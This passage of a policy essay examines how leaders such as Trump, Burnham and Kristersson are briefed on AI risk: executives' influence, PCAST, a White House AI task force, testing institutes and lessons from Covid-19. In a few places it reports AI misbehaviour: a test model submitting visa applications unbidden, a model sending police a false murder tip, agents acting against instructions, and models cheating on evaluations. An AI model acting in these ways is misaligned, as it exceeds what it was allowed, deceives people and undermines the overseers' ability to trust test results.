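| Biden | Executives, advocates, PCAST and the Cabinet, 2023 | What AI could do, with a rogue AI in the film | An executive order, since revoked |
| Sunak | Three chief executives, May 2023 | Disinformation, national security and existential threats | A summit and a testing institute |
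| Starmer | Clifford, 2024–25 | Economic opportunities | A plan for wider use of AI |
| Burnham | Two chief executives and the AI Security Institute, November 2026 | Loss of control and rapidly improving cyber skills | A Cabinet committee and a plan for the G20 |
| Von der Leyen | Three chief executives' statements, 2025 | Rapid progress | A forecast in a budget speech |
| Xi | Zheng and unknown advisers, 2025 | National competition and technological risks | Calls for better chips and new laws |

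Leaders heard about the most extreme AI risks from people inside government as well as outside it. The heads of three leading AI companies discussed existential threats with Sunak in 2023, and in 2026 government officials who had their own test results warned Burnham about loss of control. Competition and growth featured more when leaders appointed someone to promote AI, as Starmer did with Clifford.

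According to EconoTimes' *Burnham Seeks AI and Economic Advisers for Downing Street* (2026), Burnham was looking for an adviser in October 2026 to help prepare for AI's effect on work, especially for new graduates. The adviser would also cover frontier AI and its use in public services.

Leaders in different countries may also think they have independent confirmation when they have been listening to the same people. Amodei and Altman both met Sunak and both influenced von der Leyen's forecast. Amodei then spoke to Burnham, who planned to call Altman too. If Burnham and von der Leyen compared what they had learned, some of their agreement would come from these shared sources.

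### Leaders who ask a chatbot

Swedish prime minister Ulf Kristersson said in an interview that he regularly used ChatGPT and the French chatbot LeChat for "a second opinion". He asked them what other countries had done and whether his government should "think the complete opposite", iAfrica reported. Simone Fischer-Hübner, a computer security researcher at Karlstad University, warned that people must be very careful with such tools. Kristersson's spokesperson replied that he did not use sensitive information, according to UNN's *We didn't vote for ChatGPT*.

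A chatbot is an informal channel with no gatekeeper. A prime minister can consult one at any hour, ask it to explain a technical term repeatedly and admit to not understanding the answer, which is harder in front of a minister or a Nobel laureate. Kristersson's habit of asking for the opposite view is sensible, because an adviser who can guess a leader's opinion may repeat it, and a chatbot may do the same if the wording of a question reveals that opinion.

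A leader who asks ChatGPT how strictly to regulate AI is consulting the product of a company that has an interest in the answer, since the rules would affect it. The answer may be fair, but the leader can't easily check. Asking a second company's chatbot helps a little, though both have learned from much of the same public writing and may share the same mistakes.

Chatbots are also better suited to explaining a risk than to raising the alarm about it, because they usually respond only when asked. Szilard, by contrast, looked for a way to reach Roosevelt because he thought the president needed to know about uranium. Kristersson's office said he kept sensitive information out of his chatbot conversations. This protects secrets, but it also means the chatbot doesn't have the classified reports and unpublished test results that a prime minister might most need help to understand.

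## Who has told President Trump about AI risk, and through which channels?

Donald Trump's best-documented personal contact on AI is Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which dominates the market for AI chips. On 14 September 2026 Trump phoned Huang during a summit and called fears about AI a "hoax". Two weeks later he had lunch with Huang and other executives, some of whom had been asking for more caution. In October a government task force asked PCAST, the president's council of outside advisers, to assess the risks of AI. Trump had appointed Huang to PCAST in March.

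Little is known about what Trump and Huang say to each other in private. The accounts come from the two men, other politicians and anonymous sources, and mostly concern China or Nvidia rather than the dangers of AI.

### Huang's first meeting with Trump

*Trump's Big Bet on Jensen Huang* (Spiering, 2026) reports that Huang first met Trump on 31 January 2025, eleven days into Trump's second term. Chinese companies had just released models that were about as powerful as American ones and cheaper. People familiar with the meeting told Spiering that Huang and David Sacks, an AI investor, were among the first technology leaders to offer Trump a way to compete with China. Huang and Sacks wanted the government to remove the obstacles to faster development.

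Huang therefore warned Trump about losing to China, rather than about losing control of AI. Like Einstein in his letter to Roosevelt, he urged building faster. Spiering published this account in December 2026, while Congress was investigating whether Nvidia's chips had reached China, so people close to the meeting had a reason to stress Huang's patriotism.

Huang makes a similar case in public. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), his written testimony to the Senate, he said the United States must win the global competition in AI. He wants the world to build its AI on American technology and the United States to get the most advanced chips first. He also supports open models, partly because researchers can examine them and improve their safety. Nvidia would probably sell more chips if the government followed this advice, though that does not make the advice wrong.

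### The "hoax" call

By mid-September 2026, several technology executives were publicly urging stronger safeguards. *Trump calls Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang during summit* (Compton, 2026) reports that Trump rejected their warnings in his surprise call to Huang and dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity.

The call is good evidence of what Trump was willing to say in public, but weak evidence that Huang had persuaded him, because Trump was the one giving an opinion. He gave it to someone who was likely to agree, which suggests he was not trying to test it. *Understanding Jensen Huang's AI optimism and how it influences President Trump* (Donevan, Ermyas and Summers, 2026) describes Huang as "a relentless AI optimist with the president's ear".

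The call also shows that Trump had heard in some form that some people were afraid of AI, since he was responding to their warnings, and that he did not believe them.

### Lunch at the White House

The guests at Trump's lunch on 29 September disagreed about the danger. *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic had called that month for the leading companies to slow down. Elon Musk and Sam Altman of OpenAI had asked for time for safety measures to catch up, while Huang and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had played down the concerns. The Associated Press named Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, among the guests, but not Altman. The day before the lunch, OpenAI had halted the release of a new model over safety concerns.

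Trump posted a seating chart that put Huang, who had dismissed the alarm, on his right and Musk, who had helped to raise it, on his left. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also attended.

This conversation gave Trump a better chance to hear both sides than a call to one friend would have. If Amodei made an alarming claim, Huang could dispute it in front of the president, and Amodei could likewise challenge Huang. But nobody has published a record of the conversation, so it is unclear whether anyone explained why they were worried. Trump told reporters afterwards that the executives widely agreed on "self-regulation". Executives could support that whether or not they fear AI, because it commits them to less than a law would.

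Trump also announced that he and the companies had signed a voluntary accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six AI companies signed it and that it covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make the commitments legally binding. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summarized the terms critically: "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

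The accord could improve what Trump knows about AI only if the audit results reach the government. Audits reported only to a company's board may still make the company safer.

On the same day, Trump promised never to "stifle" AI and described its development as a race with China with no second place. The two countries had agreed the week before to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. Trump said he had not wanted to do anything with China, because the United States was ahead.

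### A council of executives

The members of Trump's official technology advisory body, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), are much like the people at the lunch. Trump named the first 13 in March 2026, 12 from business and one, the physicist John Martinis, from a university. In his first term, eight of the 15 people who served on the council were university scientists (Taylor, 2026, *White House Announces PCAST Members*). Scientific American's *Trump's new science panel includes 9 tech billionaires* leaves out the chair and counts seven academic scientists among 13 members. By either count, they made up just over half. Under Joe Biden, 19 of the 28 members were academic researchers.

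Taylor found that earlier presidents usually filled the business seats with heads of research or chief technology officers, while almost all of the new members are current or former chief executives. Chief executives are less likely than heads of research to have seen a worrying test result, but more likely to be able to act on it.

Some members have strong technical backgrounds. Martinis shared a Nobel Prize in 2025, and three of the executives have doctorates from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Laura Greene, a physicist who served on Biden's council, called Martinis and Lisa Su, the head of the chip company AMD, "outstanding, both in science and technology". Kenny Evans, a science policy specialist at Rice University, said that a president's council has always reflected his priorities. That makes the council less useful for telling a president that his priorities are wrong.

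None of the 13 members comes from Anthropic, OpenAI or Musk's companies, whose leaders had asked for caution by the time of the lunch. Huang and Zuckerberg, the two executives the Associated Press singled out for playing down the danger, are both members. Trump chose them six months before that argument, so he may not have picked them for their views on it. FACA's loose rule on balanced membership allowed him to choose them whether or not their views were the reason.

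Sacks became co-chair of PCAST with Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office. At the time he was also Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, and he had received ethics waivers for that role. Sacks wrote that the council would help ensure that America "leads—and wins" in AI. The White House said that PCAST would focus on what new technologies would mean for American workers. Neither statement mentioned assessing whether AI was dangerous.

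### The Super Intelligence Force

Another official body gave PCAST that job seven months later. On 4 October Trump announced a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and called the Super Intelligence Force, after Trump's preferred name for AI. Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists three other senior officials as members: Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Vance and Bessent are also members, according to Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026).

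The group reports to Trump and to his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. This gives it a more direct route to the president than most advisory bodies have had, and involves his main gatekeeper from the start.

The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which gave it 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to complete its work. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that it agreed at the same meeting to commission a report from PCAST on three areas of risk. These are cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems; biosecurity and other technologies with both peaceful and harmful uses; and "model control and accountability". The last is the closest to the fears Trump had called a hoax a month earlier.

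Michael is also building a system for AI companies to report incidents. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the system should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (users getting around a model's safeguards). The task force's first case involved a test model at Anthropic that had submitted visa applications. The task force's leaders told companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification".

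This system could be more valuable than the PCAST report. A record of incidents would give Trump facts to weigh against the opinions of the executives he knows, and it would keep growing after the 120 days were over. But companies usually learn of an incident first and could decide not to report it. The White House says the task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its October meeting, so it is unclear how it would punish a company that did not report an incident.

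According to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026), Clayton may also let the industry set up its own organisation to write safety and security standards. That would draw on the companies' expertise but make the government even more dependent on them to say what counts as a problem.

### The government's own testers

The United States also has officials who test AI models at a centre in the Commerce Department. They could tell Trump whether the executives' claims are plausible, as the AI Security Institute could tell Andy Burnham in Britain. According to the Associated Press story of November 2026, the officials were already reporting informally to a White House office.

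Informal contact may bring a worrying test result to the White House within hours, before the Commerce Department has approved a report. But it also lets White House staff question or discourage a finding before anyone writes it down. The American testers may be as close to Trump as the British institute is to Burnham, but there is no public letter from them.

The story relies on unnamed sources and concerns who the staff talk to. It is not evidence that anyone changed a test result.

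### Adviser, friend and seller

A president can normally check what a friend tells him by asking an official committee. Trump has less chance to do that with Huang, because Huang is a member of the committee, PCAST. If PCAST reports that the risks are manageable, Trump may take this as independent support for what Huang has told him, although the report could partly reflect Huang's own opinion. A warning from PCAST would be much harder to dismiss, because many of its members stand to lose money if the government restricts AI.

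Of the report's three parts, Huang has the most at stake in model control, which could lead to limits on training. Nvidia has little to lose from better defences against biological weapons, and its customers might welcome better cybersecurity.

The report may be more independent than the list of members suggests. Subcommittees do most of PCAST's work, and staff at the Science and Technology Policy Institute, a government-funded research centre, largely prepare its reports. The task force also plans to consult frontier developers, which should let Anthropic and OpenAI give their views. But members who dislike a draft have the standing to demand changes, and outsiders would probably never see the earlier version, because PCAST keeps its drafts private.

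The council also lacks relevant expertise. In March, Vaughan Cooper, an evolutionary biologist at the University of Pittsburgh, complained that it did not have "a single biologist". The task force then asked the council to assess biosecurity. Trump could appoint up to 11 more members, and a few infectious disease specialists would help with that assessment more than another chief executive would.

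### Trump rescues Huang

In November 2026 Huang needed Trump's help. He had lost his job at Nvidia after admitting to an affair with Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman whom American officials reportedly suspected of having ties to Chinese intelligence. She had been an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore company that the Justice Department is investigating over possible breaches of export controls. The department had not concluded that she was a spy, and Huang testified that he never gave her confidential information.

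Nvidia's board first refused to take Huang back, then reinstated him on 23 November. Trump took much of the credit, saying, "The board decided to do what we wanted them to do" (Huamani and Madhani, 2026, *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*). Trump had spoken to Huang the day before, and he said his administration had assured the company that Huang's return raised no national security concerns.

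Congress then asked Huang about these contacts. House members questioned him in private for more than 11 hours on 1 December. Representative Ro Khanna said afterwards that Huang had told them Vance urged Nvidia's board to reinstate him (Lotz, 2026, *Huang told lawmakers Vance urged Nvidia board to reinstate him*). Two days later, Huang gave the Senate Banking Committee a milder version in public, saying Vance had offered to make officials available to reassure the board (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). Both accounts could be accurate, and Trump's own words fit the stronger one.

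Huang also told the senators that Trump had called him twice while he was out of the job. Trump has described one conversation, in which Huang promised to work harder than before. Neither man has said that they discussed the risks of AI.

Trump had economic reasons to intervene. Nvidia's shares had lost almost half their value since peaking in October, and rose 33% when the market opened after the announcement. PBS News' *Why Trump believed he needed to get Jensen Huang back on top* (2026) explains that Trump had staked the country's economic growth on AI. During the Senate hearing, he wrote on social media that he did not want to preside over a "Financial Collapse".

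This dependence may distort the advice Trump gets more than Huang's friendship does. If Trump believes that doubts about AI could crash the stock market, a warning about AI's dangers is bad news for him as well as for Nvidia, and it would still be bad news for him if a more neutral adviser replaced Huang.

### The case for listening to executives

The administration has a reasonable case for relying on these people. Executives know what their companies plan to build, and they can promise safeguards on the spot, as they did at the lunch. A council of professors could only recommend an audit inside Meta or Google, not order one. The administration has also moved quickly, with a task force working 31 days after Trump called the fears a hoax.

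Competition with China is the administration's main argument against restrictions. If American companies slowed down and Chinese companies did not, the United States could lose its lead and much of its influence over how other countries use AI. This is a serious concern, and Amodei's call for the leading companies to slow down does not address it unless Chinese companies also agree.

But Huang is an awkward person to make this argument. He told the senators that Nvidia should be able to sell older chips abroad, including to China, if the government allowed it. He said more sales would bring in more tax revenue, which could pay for the American military. Senator Katie Britt, a Republican, called his position "totally unacceptable". A White House spokesperson said that the most advanced American chips must go to American innovators.

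Huang argues that the United States should build AI faster because it is competing with China, and that selling chips to China would help it win. These positions are compatible if China comes to depend on American chips that are a generation behind. But both policies would increase Nvidia's revenue, so Trump should want someone without shares in the company to check whether that dependence would really hold China back.

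Critics in both parties doubt that the administration has done this. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, accused Huang of putting national security at risk for profit and asked "why our government let him do that" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, asked whether companies could be trusted with such sensitive technology without "perpetual oversight". A Justice Department official said there was no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

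The hearing was about export controls, so most of this criticism concerned chips reaching China. Warren also called for limits on AI development, but even Huang's critics spent much less time on whether he had given Trump a misleading picture of AI's dangers.

### Why did Trump's tone change?

By November Trump was more willing to admit that AI had risks, although he still opposed strict rules.

| Date in 2026 | What Trump said or did | What had happened before |
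|---|---|---|
| 14 September | Called fears about AI a "hoax" | Executives had urged stronger safeguards |
| 29 September | Said companies "have to self-police" | OpenAI had halted a release, and executives had come to lunch |
| 4 October | Announced the task force | Six companies had signed the accord |
| Early November | Said "I don't mind guardrails" | The midterm election campaign |
| 19 November | Said AI's "bad elements" need careful management, but opposed "robust regulation" | Democrats had won control of Congress, and Huang had lost his job |

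Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026) reports the first November remark. Trump added the condition that guardrails must not leave the United States far behind China. Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026) reports that he made the second remark to foreign leaders.

Incidents probably had some effect. Companies had been reporting more cases of AI agents acting against instructions or out of control, and the task force began its work with one such case. But executives had already issued public warnings when Trump made the "hoax" remark, so those warnings had not been enough to convince him by then. OpenAI's halted release may have influenced him more, because the company was giving up sales, at least for a time.

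Trump announced the task force a month before the vote, so the election results cannot explain it, though fear of losing could. At the lunch, executives agreed to help reduce bipartisan local opposition to data centres, and Trump predicted that the centres would become "very popular". He was clearly thinking about public opinion that day, but it is not possible to tell how much of his later support for guardrails came from the same concern and how much from a new belief about AI.

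The executives' influence is easier to see in the response Trump chose. They offered to police themselves, and he repeated the idea to reporters immediately after the lunch. Amodei had asked for a slowdown, which would have been a stronger measure, and did not get it. This suggests that the companies affected what Trump was willing to do about AI, whether or not any of them changed his mind about the danger.

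Huang's absence from Nvidia provides a small test of his influence on Trump. On 19 November, just after the board had refused to take Huang back, Trump still told foreign leaders that he opposed robust regulation. Trump may have held that view before he met Huang, or he may have learned it from him and kept it. Trump also had not stopped listening to Huang, since they spoke at least twice while Huang was out of the job.

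## How could leaders be briefed on advanced AI?

The briefing Andy Burnham received in November 2026 had most of what a leader needs, including findings from government testers and a chance to question the developers. Few governments could quickly copy it. Many lack the technical knowledge to police AI and rely on companies to regulate themselves, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), and even the British testers need the developers' cooperation.

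Proposals for better briefings include giving a science adviser direct access to the leader and legally protecting company staff who warn of dangers. The Covid-19 pandemic is a useful test of several of them, because British scientists had to explain a fast-growing danger to Prime Minister Boris Johnson, who found the numbers difficult.

### Why AI is hard to explain to a leader

In 1939 physicists in many countries could read about fission in the same journals, but most of the evidence about a new AI model comes from the company that trains it. Officials may hear of a failure only when the company reports it. The people who know the model best usually work for that company, so they have a stake in what the government decides. Experts also disagree about how serious the danger is, as Dario Amodei and Jensen Huang have in public.

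Advice goes out of date quickly too. The International AI Safety Report, a survey of the evidence for policymakers, first appeared in January 2025. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained why they had to publish an update before the next edition.

Leaders also need test results explained, because a score alone does not show how much the testers spent or whether the model cheated. The UK AI Security Institute has warned that cheap tests can understate what a model could do in a cyberattack, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). In July 2026 the institute also reported that models had cheated in its evaluations.

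### The official channels in 2026

The UK AI Security Institute has tested frontier models since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. When Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026 but withheld it from the public, the institute was the only government body outside the United States to get access for safety testing. It released its findings six days after the announcement, The Star reported.

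Its work can also inform arguments about competition. In July the institute and its American counterpart jointly tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that it trailed the leading American models in cyber capability. A president who hears from executives that China is about to overtake the United States could ask for more such tests.

Developers give the institute access voluntarily. In August 2026 Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, defended this system but declined to rule out a law requiring access, according to eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). Without such a law, a company can refuse access to the model it is most worried about.

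The International AI Safety Report covers more of the science but is slower. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated someone to its advisory panel, while its authors had full control of the content (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026)). It makes no specific policy recommendations, according to the Australian government's *International AI safety report 2026*. The second edition came out on 3 February and was meant to inform discussions at a summit in India shortly afterwards (PR Newswire, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026)).

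The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve until February 2029 and will report every year, according to Minkara, of the UN's information centre in Washington. The panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, less than five months after the members' term began. It found that safeguards could not keep pace with AI's growing capabilities, and it plans a full report in 2027, according to the United Nations (2026). Trump is unlikely to read the panel's reports, since the United States voted against the panel when the General Assembly approved it by 117 votes to 2 (Euronews, *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm*, 2026).

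PSAC and the White House science office foresaw many of the crises of the 1970s, but their reports had little effect on top policymakers. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, was therefore too optimistic about how governments work when he said at the launch, "We can no longer say we did not know" (UN News (2026)).

The two international reports are also less independent of each other than they look, so their agreement should not count as two separate opinions. The United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026) shows that Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist, chairs the safety report and co-chairs the UN panel with Maria Ressa.

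Intelligence agencies brief leaders in secret, so outsiders cannot tell what they report about AI. The agencies may learn things about foreign developers that no company would tell a British or American tester. They also have some influence over AI policy already. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the US director of national intelligence co-leads the task force. Adam Beaumont, who served as interim director of the UK AI Security Institute, was previously chief AI officer at GCHQ, a British intelligence agency. But if Keren Yarhi-Milo is right that intelligence organisations favour what they are used to counting, they may tell leaders more about a rival's chips than about whether anyone can control its models.

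| Channel | Access to models | Speed | Known use by a head of government |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Tests before release, if the developer agrees | Six days for Mythos | Burnham, November 2026 |
| International AI Safety Report | Reviews existing evidence | Yearly, with interim updates | None known |
| UN scientific panel | Reviews existing evidence | Yearly, with the first full report in 2027 | None known |
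| Intelligence briefings | Secret | Secret | Secret |

### How scientists advised Boris Johnson

Early in 2020 the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) brought together experts on the new virus. Its advice reached Johnson through Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser and now chair of Burnham's AI Taskforce, and Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer for England. Hallett (2025), in *Core decision-making and political governance*, a report of the public inquiry she chaired, found that the two advisers spoke several times a day and nearly always agreed.

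The BBC reported that the attempt to contain the virus had failed by 12 March, but the scientists did not advise a change because they did not know how widely the virus had spread. A day later it was clear that cases were several times higher than they had estimated. The government advised people to keep their distance on 16 March and ordered a lockdown on 23 March. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* concludes that the lockdown should have come a week earlier, which modelling suggests would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by July.

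Johnson was not the only cause of the delay. John Edmunds, one of the modellers, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that his group had been slow to study a lockdown in detail, partly because he was not sure such radical measures were "politically acceptable". PSAC had made a similar guess in 1958, when it ruled out an earlier halt to nuclear tests. AI advisers who assume that no leader would pause development could likewise fail to work out how to pause it.

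The scientists came from a narrow circle. Vallance admitted a tendency to choose experts who were already "known". Leon Danon, a member of the modelling group, said that researchers from two London institutions dominated it and that this made its advice less robust. There was no similar committee for economics.

SAGE's minutes recorded the group's consensus but not minority opinions. The Inquiry thought this had worked reasonably well, but wanted future minutes to include the group's level of confidence and an explanation of its main uncertainties. It also recommended keeping a register of experts, refreshed through open applications, and publishing technical advice early. Advisers should give leaders a range of options, and ministers should be taught the basic scientific concepts at the start of an emergency.

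Johnson needed the teaching. In July 2020 Vallance wrote in his private notes that the prime minister "struggled with the whole concept of doubling times". Vallance did not think Johnson was unusual in this. One of the main measurements in the AI Security Institute's letter to Burnham was a doubling time, so a leader with the same difficulty could have missed much of the letter's meaning.

Ministers also confused scenarios with forecasts. A scenario shows what might happen under certain conditions, such as no new restrictions. When events turned out differently, the press and some politicians attacked the modellers for getting it wrong. Anyone who shows a leader a scenario about AI escaping human control risks the same reaction if it doesn't happen within a year or two.

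### A science adviser with direct access

James Killian, Eisenhower's science adviser, was the best-known advocate of giving science advisers easy access to the president. Regular access lets an adviser explain a difficult idea more than once, which Patrick Vallance, a former British chief scientific adviser, said was often necessary. In Britain, the chief scientific adviser has a duty to advise the prime minister but reports to the Cabinet Secretary, the country's most senior civil servant. Vallance still saw Boris Johnson often during the pandemic.

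For AI, the government went further by giving Jade Leung two jobs. She was the prime minister's AI adviser and the AI Security Institute's chief technology officer at the same time, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. An adviser who helps run the institute's tests can explain what a score means and how much to trust it, but she is badly placed to tell the prime minister that the tests are poor.

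An adviser's post costs little compared with a testing institute. The bigger risk is dependence on one person, as Churchill's trust in Frederick Lindemann showed. Relying on an adviser is safer when other scientists can see the advice and have their own way to object.

### Briefings by people who disagree

A leader could instead hear from two experts with opposing views in the same meeting. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist who advised the government during the pandemic, argued that a single agreed view gives policymakers "an overly limited set of options", though he did not propose this exact format. Jonathan Van-Tam, a deputy chief medical officer, thought that offering Johnson a range of opinions would backfire because Johnson would ask which expert to believe and end up relying on one person.

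Johnson tried something similar on 20 September 2020, when he met several scientists who disagreed with his official advisers, along with Sweden's state epidemiologist, Anders Tegnell. One of the scientists, Carl Heneghan, spoke further with Johnson and his staff until 1 November. The Inquiry later found that a short lockdown in late September or early October might have shortened or even prevented the national lockdown that began on 5 November.

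The timing suggests a weakness in these meetings, because a leader can use the disagreement to justify the choice he already prefers. But the dissenters may not have caused the delay, since Johnson also had economic and political reasons to avoid a lockdown.

Eisenhower took a better approach in 1957, when he told his advisers to find out whether the rival scientists could agree. Before a briefing, two AI experts could write a page on what they agree about, where they differ and which test result would change their minds. This would take several days of their time and perhaps an hour of the leader's.

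Choosing the experts is harder. Two independent researchers who had both seen the developers' unpublished results would be better than Amodei and Huang, who run companies with a stake in the answer. The organiser would also have to avoid giving half of the meeting to a view that few specialists hold.

### Testers who report to the leader

Rishi Sunak, who created the AI Security Institute, said that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework". Government testers give a leader facts that do not depend on a company's honesty, but only if their findings reach the leader intact. Officials can withhold them, as Lyman Briggs did with Britain's atomic findings.

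The simplest safeguard is for testers to write to the leader directly and publish as much of the letter as security allows, as the institute did in November. Publication makes it harder for ministers to misrepresent the findings, as the Pentagon misrepresented its scientists' advice on missile defence. Readers still cannot tell from the published letter whether anyone softened an earlier draft.

Reports sent directly to a leader need to be short, and the testers should write the summary themselves. Otherwise the leader's staff will interpret the advice, as Lyndon Johnson's staff did with Donald Hornig's memos.

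The United States is also trying private auditors. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that six companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 and have set January dates for control standards and board reviews. This would spare the government some of the cost of testing, but a company that hires its own auditor can choose a lenient one.

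### A duty to report serious incidents

Trump's task force is the main advocate of mandatory reporting. In October 2026 it told AI companies to disclose incidents involving their models immediately and repair any harm. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, called this a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over the companies.

The case that prompted the order shows what a reporting duty could achieve. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that an Anthropic test model submitted one visa application through the State Department's website in May and 19 more in August. The company discovered the incidents in late September and told the department on 8 October. The department had not processed any of the applications, and nobody had hacked its systems. Police in Philadelphia also said that an Anthropic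 model had sent them a false tip about a murder.

About five months passed between the first application and the report, but Anthropic knew about the incidents for only about the last two weeks. Closer monitoring of the model might have saved months, compared with the days that a duty to report would have saved. Governments should therefore require developers to look for incidents as well as report them.

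The task force called reporting "not optional" but did not name a penalty for failing to report. Without a penalty, a company that reports an incident may fare worse than one that keeps quiet, because only the company that reports gets the bad publicity. If the reporting duty is too broad, a serious warning could also get lost among hundreds of trivial ones, so someone would have to decide which incidents the leader needs to hear about.

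### Protected routes for company staff

A company might not report a risk that its managers do not believe is real. Legal protection would let employees take evidence to a named official without losing their jobs or being sued for breaking a confidentiality agreement. Former employees of AI companies were giving public warnings in early 2026, according to Euronews, but their knowledge goes out of date soon after they leave.

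Roy Woodruff's experience at Livermore supports the proposal, because his objections to Edward Teller's laser claims would have reached Washington sooner through a protected route.

It would not have settled who was right, since other scientists disagreed about those claims too. An official who receives a warning needs technical staff who can check it while keeping trade secrets safe. The AI Security Institute could probably do this for Britain, since it already works with the developers' models.

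### Crisis exercises

In an exercise, leaders practise making decisions in an imaginary emergency. Richard Clarke's 1998 exercise on biological attacks, for example, exposed confusion about who would impose a quarantine. In an AI exercise, leaders could work out who has the power to make a developer shut down a model, and how much evidence that person would want first. It is better to answer these questions before there is clear evidence of a sharp acceleration in AI progress.

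The pandemic showed why governments need a plan. When the first lockdown began, none of the four governments in the United Kingdom knew when or how they would end it, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry.

An exercise requires little except the leader's time, which is probably why a deputy often attends instead. It can also mislead, as Clarke's may have done, so a sceptic should review the scenario and tell the leader how likely it is.

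### Published records of private meetings

Transparency International UK wants stricter lobbying rules, including fuller records of contacts between companies and ministers. If a government promptly published who had spoken to the leader, when and about what, rival experts would know which claims to answer. The leader's own advisers could also see whose opinions were competing with theirs.

SAGE offers some evidence on whether openness damages advice. At first the government kept SAGE's membership and minutes secret. David King, a former chief scientific adviser, responded by setting up a rival group, Independent SAGE, which worked in public. From 29 May 2020 the government published SAGE's minutes, usually within two weeks of each meeting, and the committee carried on working. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry heard that most SAGE participants would have welcomed publication from the start.

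But the public abused some of the scientists, and Whitty feared that naming them might discourage others from helping. Company executives might be less willing than scientists to speak frankly if they knew investors would read the minutes. A record of the subject and the main request would be a reasonable compromise.

### Are official bodies too slow, or too easy to pack?

Official bodies can work quickly, though some are slow. Graham Medley, who co-chaired the pandemic modelling group, estimated that reaching a consensus delayed its advice by two days at most. The AI Security Institute published its Mythos findings in less than a week. In March 2020, missing data hindered the scientists more than their procedures did, so a government that wants faster warnings about AI should start by getting better access to AI companies' test results.

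Packing a committee with people who share the leader's views is a more serious problem, and FACA does little to prevent it. Open recruitment, as the Inquiry recommended, makes packing more visible. The International AI Safety Report is better protected, because dozens of governments nominate its advisers and none of them controls the text. But it is further from any one leader, who can easily ignore it. Using both national and international bodies makes sense, since a leader's own advisers would have to explain any disagreement with the international scientists.

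### Can anyone make a leader listen?

No briefing can make a leader follow advice. Boris Johnson heard from his scientists throughout the pandemic, yet his government lifted most restrictions in England on 4 July 2020 after advice that this was high-risk. Better briefings can still help leaders who have not made up their minds, as the experiment with Brazilian mayors suggests. Publishing advice also gives leaders a reason to read it, because legislators can ask them why they rejected it.

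### Would disclosure drive the talks elsewhere?

Stricter rules would probably push some business into private conversations, many of which the American and British rules already leave out. Nobody has measured how much business moves this way. The best answer is to apply the same rule to calls, messages, dinners and formal meetings, so that a leader gains nothing by choosing one over another. Enforcement would still depend largely on the leader's staff, who keep the diary and may not know about every call.
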